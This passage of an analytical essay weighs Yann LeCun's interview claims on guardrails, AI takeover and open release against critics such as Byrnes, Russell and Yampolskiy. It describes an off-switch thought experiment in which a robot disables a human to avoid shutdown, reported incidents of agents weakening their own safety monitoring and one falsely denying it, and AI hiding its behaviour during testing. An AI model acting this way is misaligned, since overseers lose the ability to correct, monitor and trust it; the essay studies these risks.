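total cost = task cost + w₁ × guardrail₁ + w₂ × guardrail₂ + …

A guardrail for a kitchen robot carrying a pan of hot oil could add a huge penalty to any plan that brings the pan within a metre of a person. The planner would reject such a plan before the robot moved, and engineers could change the distance without retraining the world model. In slides from the same month as the episode, LeCun (2024) called such systems "controllable & safe" by design, "not by fine-tuning".

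That is an advantage where a machine can measure the danger. But the guardrails LeCun suggested to Fridman were "obey humans" and an exception for orders that would hurt other people. No sensor measures obedience, so another network would have to judge it.

Steven Byrnes had criticized this part of the design in May 2023, in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In his earlier paper, LeCun gives the machine a fixed component, the intrinsic cost, that measures its "discomfort". He suggests including hunger, pain and curiosity, along with pleasure at human joy. Byrnes argues that the first three work against human control. For instance, a machine that dislikes a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply. He adds that designers can't simply leave out all such drives, because a machine may need curiosity to learn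 at all.

Byrnes then tries to work out how the kinder drives might function, because the paper describes them in only a few phrases. People could watch the robot's video and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. Engineers would train a network to reproduce the scores, freeze it, and put it inside the cost. Byrnes imagines a machine that straps people to beds and gives them endless heroin, which would score very well because the people are delighted and keep thanking it.

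More broadly, Byrnes argues that a planner searches for whatever scores best and will tend to find situations unlike any in the training frames, where the score is wrong. LeCun's design also includes a critic, a network that learns to estimate future costs, and the planner can exploit its mistakes in the same way. A commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's representations, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help a little, but people would then have to label states they can't easily interpret, and those representations would keep changing as the machine learned, while the cost had to stay fixed. Another reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposed changes to the architecture to address his objections.

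LeCun addressed this kind of worry in the interview, though he didn't mention Byrnes. He said that designing guardrails would not be simple and that no mathematical proof would show a system to be safe. He expected that some guardrails would be wrong and that engineers would correct them, much as they spent decades making jet engines reliable. On Twitter he has said that alignment (giving AI the aims its designers intend) will be manageable, but that any view of it is speculation until somebody has a design for human-level AI.

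This answer doesn't resolve Byrnes's objection. LeCun's architecture gives engineers a place to put a goal such as "obey humans", but nobody knows how to specify that goal, and trial and error only works if people can notice and survive the failures. Byrnes thinks the problem could take a long time to solve even with trial and error, so he thinks researchers should solve it before they finish the rest of the machine. He agrees with LeCun that language models are a dead end. In *Munk AI debate* he writes that their biggest disagreement is probably over whether LeCun knows, even in outline, how to make a human-level AI that stays subservient.

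### Can a machine learn to drive in 20 hours?

LeCun's examples of the 17-year-old driver and the child who clears the table illustrate Moravec's paradox. The paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that chess and integrals are easy for computers, but things that people do without thinking are hard. LeCun told Fridman that robotics would not make significant progress until machines could learn world models.

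Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but they don't meet his test, which was about how quickly a machine learns. Researchers are trying to apply his method, JEPA, to driving, for example in *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026).

V-JEPA 2 can be roughly compared with the teenager. Its million hours of video are like the teenager's childhood, and its 62 hours of robot recordings are like the driving lessons. A 17-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 99,000 hours of experience. With ten times as much experience and three times as many hours of lessons, V-JEPA 2 could pick things up and put them down. The comparison is not entirely fair to V-JEPA 2, because children also handle objects throughout those years, while it was trained mostly on video. Still, LeCun's approach has not yet come close to the efficiency he criticises other systems for lacking.

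At the time of the interview, Meta's researchers could send a robot dog to the fridge to fetch a can, provided it had been trained to recognise the object. Clearing a dinner table is harder because, besides picking up and placing objects as V-JEPA 2 does, a robot would have to stack plates of different shapes, keep glasses upright and decide what to do with leftovers.

### How long will it take?

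LeCun now has a company devoted to the problem, AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that it has $1.03 billion in funding and that preprints from his circle in May found current models still brittle. With partners, the company has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. In September, Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

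In March 2024 LeCun told Fridman that building all the parts and making them work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more". His forecasts have varied. In a June 2023 debate, Byrnes understood him to say that human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that at a later conference session LeCun thought it possible within 5 to 10 years. He still expected it to need a different architecture from today's LLMs.

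The shorter forecast makes Byrnes's problem more urgent. LeCun is counting on years of work with machines as clever as cats to find out which guardrails are effective, and five years would leave little time for that.

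## Would AI take over, and is open release safer?

LeCun expects no AI system or company to get far ahead of the rest. He says progress will be gradual and each advance will spread quickly, partly because engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs. His confidence that AI won't take over and his support for open release both depend on this expectation. In his view, a machine that escaped control would face others just as capable, and secrecy would mostly keep AI from the public, since determined rivals would rebuild it anyway.

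### Will superintelligence arrive as an event?

LeCun expects gradual progress, so he thinks engineers will learn about safety from weaker machines first. A few months later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy disputed a similar point from a tweet by LeCun, which argued that people control AI's risks because they build it. Yampolskiy replied that engineers no longer decide what a model will be able to do. They supply data and computing power, the model grows like a plant, and they test it afterwards to find out what it can do. He imagined a nine-month training run that starts at about human level. If the model became superintelligent after two months, it would train for another seven before anybody tested it.

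Fridman doubted that one model could help people write emails and the next could destroy civilisation. Yampolskiy said he would agree to the next training run if engineers could correctly list the new model's abilities beforehand, but they can't.

AI can improve steadily from year to year while each company still jumps from one finished model to the next. Faster progress makes those jumps larger, and progress has sped up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Many people expect a hard takeoff to begin this way, although this speedup is not one itself. Faster progress also leaves less time to learn from weaker machines.

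Many of the AI disasters people fear could happen without a hard takeoff, in which superintelligence arrives overnight. LeCun had tweeted that the "only" reason people panic about AI risk is the myth of the hard takeoff, which Wright called "preposterously misleading". Some critics worry that criminals will use AI to crash the financial system, or to blind so many satellites that a superpower overreacts. Others fear that careless people will cause chaos by accident. Even if LeCun is right that a hard takeoff won't happen, he has answered only some of his critics.

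### Does a machine need a desire to dominate?

LeCun argues that a desire to dominate has to be hardwired, as it is in chimpanzees but not in orangutans. He compares future AI to a staff smarter than their boss. He has managed such people and finds it "a wonderful thing". A commenter on *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* objected that orangutans do seek power when their offspring's survival depends on it.

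A more serious objection grants LeCun everything he says about apes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put it to him in a public exchange in 2019, which a LessWrong member preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In Russell's example, quoted in *Fetch The Coffee!*, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some probability p that a human will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and pressing the button costs c, the robot can expect:

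without pressing: 1 − p

after pressing: 1 − c

The robot does better by pressing whenever c is less than p. If pressing has no downside, any chance of being switched off is enough to make it worthwhile. The robot presses because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off, even though it has no survival instinct or wish to rule. Money, spare batteries and backup copies would also help with almost any goal, so a good planner has a reason to acquire them. AI safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence*.

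LeCun would rely on guardrails. If designers add a penalty w for pressing the button, the robot presses it only when c + w is less than p, and a penalty of 1 prevents that. But the designers must also anticipate other actions, such as the robot locking the kitchen door or persuading the human to go for a walk. This leads back to Byrnes's objection that nobody knows how to specify a goal such as "obey humans".

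A machine might also gain power without visible conflict. Yampolskiy suggested that it could behave well for years while gathering resources, and that people would demand to put it in charge of important systems if it ran them better.

The evidence from 2026 fits Russell's argument better than it fits the idea of machines that want to rule. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Soon afterwards, ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation. An agent can weaken monitoring without any drive to dominate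 if the monitoring gets in the way of its task.

These incidents fall far short of a takeover, and METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report helps explain why. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This gives some support to LeCun's low estimate of the current risk, but that support will weaken as models improve.

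LeCun's argument that AI will obey doesn't apply to the agents companies have deployed since the interview, because those agents are built on language models, which he called uncontrollable.

### Are jet engines a good comparison?

LeCun compares AI safety to turbojet safety. Engineers refined turbojets over decades, without any general theory of safe engines, until airliners could fly halfway around the world on only two. He said that neither General Electric nor the French manufacturer Snecma has a separate group for turbojet safety. Making an engine better also makes it safer, and he thinks the same is true of AI, so it needs no "specific provisions" for safety.

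General Electric did have such a group. Lean Blog's *GE Aerospace Flight Deck* (2024) covers the company's investor day, held the same month as the episode, where managers described a flight safety office independent of the part of the business responsible for each engine's profits. "We like that separation of duties," said Larry Culp, the chief executive. According to GE Aerospace's *Product safety and quality* (2024), the office also audited technical work internally and was part of the Chief Engineer's Office. In that respect, LeCun is right that safety belongs to design, but GE deliberately kept the office separate from the managers of its products.

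The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (2007) also require an engine maker to analyse the likely consequences of every failure that can reasonably be expected. Their list of hazardous effects includes "complete inability to shut the engine down". According to a copy on LegalFix, the rule limits such effects to between one in ten million and one in a billion per engine flight hour. At one in a hundred million, a fleet that flew 100 million engine hours a year would average one such effect a year.

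Since 2024 American rules have also required certain manufacturers to run a formal safety management system, according to the FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations* (2024). GE had run one voluntarily since 2013. European design organisations must also have a safety management element under EASA's *21.A.231 Scope*. The UK CAA's guidance in *AMC 21.A.239(b) Design assurance system* calls for compliance data to be checked by someone who did not create it.

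Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic raised the difference in regulation with LeCun in July 2025, in the session Digital Watch published. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving also needs testing and official approval, and that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm is small. He said an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous as the next jetliner is to blow up. An engine maker can support such an estimate with test results and millions of flight hours, but nobody has comparable data for AI systems that don't exist yet.

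Testing an AI system is also harder than testing a jet engine. Yampolskiy pointed out that the system may know it is being tested and behave accordingly. He also argued that engineers may get only one chance with a system able to kill everyone. LeCun finds it "ridiculous" to think that one slight mistake would be fatal. His view is reasonable for a machine as clever as a cat, but becomes less so as machines gain the ability to hide their mistakes or stop people from correcting them.

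### Can good AI police bad AI?

LeCun expects some groups to build AI that behaves badly, and says "my smart AI police" will deal with it. When Fridman asked about a system persuasive enough to serve as a weapon, LeCun imagined Vladimir Putin's AI trying to influence American voters. He said it would first have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, which would be just as clever and would treat the message as spam.

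This defense works best when people want protection. A spam filter works because hardly anyone wants spam, but a lonely man who enjoys talking to a recruiter for an extremist group may tell his assistant to let the recruiter's messages through. Some attacks don't pass through an assistant. Yampolskiy adds that a defender has to protect everything because an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

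The argument also requires the good side to have AI at least as capable as its opponents'. LeCun's prediction that nobody would get far ahead has been fairly accurate. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. His comparison leaves out models that companies have not released, so the real lead may be larger. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

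If criminals use open models and defenders use the best closed ones, the defenders have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before the criminals catch up. This lead helps companies that can repair their software quickly, but it helps hospitals with old equipment much less. It is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's hopes for open release, because people who rely on open assistants wouldn't have it, and it shrinks as open models get closer to the best closed ones. His AI police would be most effective if they had better models than the public, but he opposes that arrangement.

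### Who should control what people read?

LeCun's main reason for open release is political. He told Fridman nobody can build an unbiased AI system, because "bias is in the eye of the beholder". Google's Gemini had recently produced pictures of Black soldiers in Nazi uniform, and LeCun said a company that corrects its model to please some customers will offend others. Democracies deal with biased newspapers by having many of them, and he wants many AI assistants for the same reason.

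Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, but many can adapt an existing one. Besides the Indian language project, LeCun mentioned a former colleague's plan to provide medical information in local languages in Senegal, where doctors are scarce. He said the French government would never accept three companies on the American west coast controlling what its citizens read. Free release also suited Meta's business.

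Wright finds the case for diversity strong but thinks LeCun underestimates AI's power to persuade. They disagree similarly about the printing press. LeCun credits it with the Enlightenment, though he admits it also led to 200 years of religious conflict. He compares limits on AI to the Ottoman Empire's long ban on printing in Arabic. LeCun says the press mattered because people could read the Bible for themselves, while Wright thinks it mattered more that Martin Luther could distribute cheap, inflammatory pamphlets. Wright thinks an AI system that had studied someone's whole social media history could be an excellent recruiter for a cult. He admits this supports both sides, since it would also be frightening for one government or company to have a monopoly on such a tool.

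Open release may also produce less diversity than LeCun's comparison with newspapers suggests. He told Thompson that he expects one or two open models to dominate, with two or three proprietary ones serving smaller markets. Thousands of assistants would then be built on the same few models and share the gaps in their training data. A university in Senegal could add a language to such a model but probably couldn't afford to train a replacement.

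### What happens when anyone can alter a model?

LeCun told Thompson that open software is safer because more people examine it and fix its faults, and that researchers can't properly assess a model they can't run and modify. Yampolskiy agreed that openness has made software safer, but he objected that AI is changing from a tool into an agent, and that an open release would eventually amount to "open source weapons". He also feared that if three open models caused no disaster, people would release the fourth without much thought. Fridman expected the first serious accident to alert everybody to the danger, but Yampolskiy thought small accidents would work like vaccines and make the public less alarmed by larger ones.

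A commenter on the *Highlights* post asked how LeCun intends to keep guardrails on open systems. In the interview, he had proposed a minimum set that everyone would agree on and each community could add to. But anyone who has the code and the weights can disable a guardrail by multiplying its term in the objective function by zero. LeCun's design might make an honest user's system safer, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest user from disabling the guardrails, and a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

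LeCun replied that the models aren't dangerous enough for this to matter. He told Fridman that a growing number of studies had found LLMs no more helpful than a search engine and a library to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. He added that written instructions help little without practical skill, and that even 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions for building a rocket engine would blow up a dozen before one worked.

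LeCun also said that not even countries use biological weapons, because they can't protect their own people from them. This is historically wrong, because Japan's army spread plague in China during the Second World War. His reasoning also offers little reassurance about a doomsday cult, which may not care whom it kills.

Later studies contradict LeCun's claim about information but partly support his claim about practical skill. In a trial that Anthropic described in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners on eight sets of biology problems that required no laboratory work. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with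 only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks. The core series of tasks was completed by 5.2 per cent of those with language models and 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, which is not a significant difference. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. Still, it is the best evidence for LeCun's view that knowing what to do does not make someone able to do it.

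Lab work therefore remains an obstacle for beginners, but less so for trained biologists, who already have the practical skills. Companies that host their own models can at least refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious customers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, and the developer can't see how they use it.

### Will most AI run on open models?

LeCun told Fridman that history was moving inevitably towards a world in which the "vast majority" of AI systems are built on open platforms. Meta, which he expected to supply one of those platforms, has since become more cautious about open release. In his letter *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Despite the commercial reasons LeCun had given for sharing Llama, in April 2026 Meta withheld the weights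 of Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory.

Chinese companies have taken over much of the role LeCun imagined for Meta. Raschka estimated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi. China's lead in open models supports LeCun's belief that good ideas can come from anywhere and that no country can keep them to itself. It fits less well with his argument about the press. Fridman had raised Gemini's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, and the leading open models now come from companies under the authority of the government that heavily censors that subject. Users elsewhere can retrain the models to fill such gaps, but only if they notice them.

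LeCun now wants countries to build an alternative together. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) contains a transcript of LeCun's keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week. He said he had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to play an important part in such a project, but "that didn't quite fly". After leaving Meta, he helped to start Project Tapestry, in which each partner trains a shared model on its own computers with its own data. The partners exchange only the model's parameters, so India, for example, could help train the model on its archives without handing them over. A first workshop in Paris in May attracted participants from Europe, India, Japan, Korea and elsewhere, along with hardware companies such as Nvidia and AMD.

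LeCun told the UN audience that open AI would win the way Linux and cheap hardware beat Sun Microsystems' proprietary servers in the early 2000s. He called the dangers of open release "very widely overstated" and likened restrictions on access to "medieval obscurantism". But he said that people will use the best system available; Tapestry would therefore have to match companies that spend billions on each generation of models. Its partners must supply their own money and computers.
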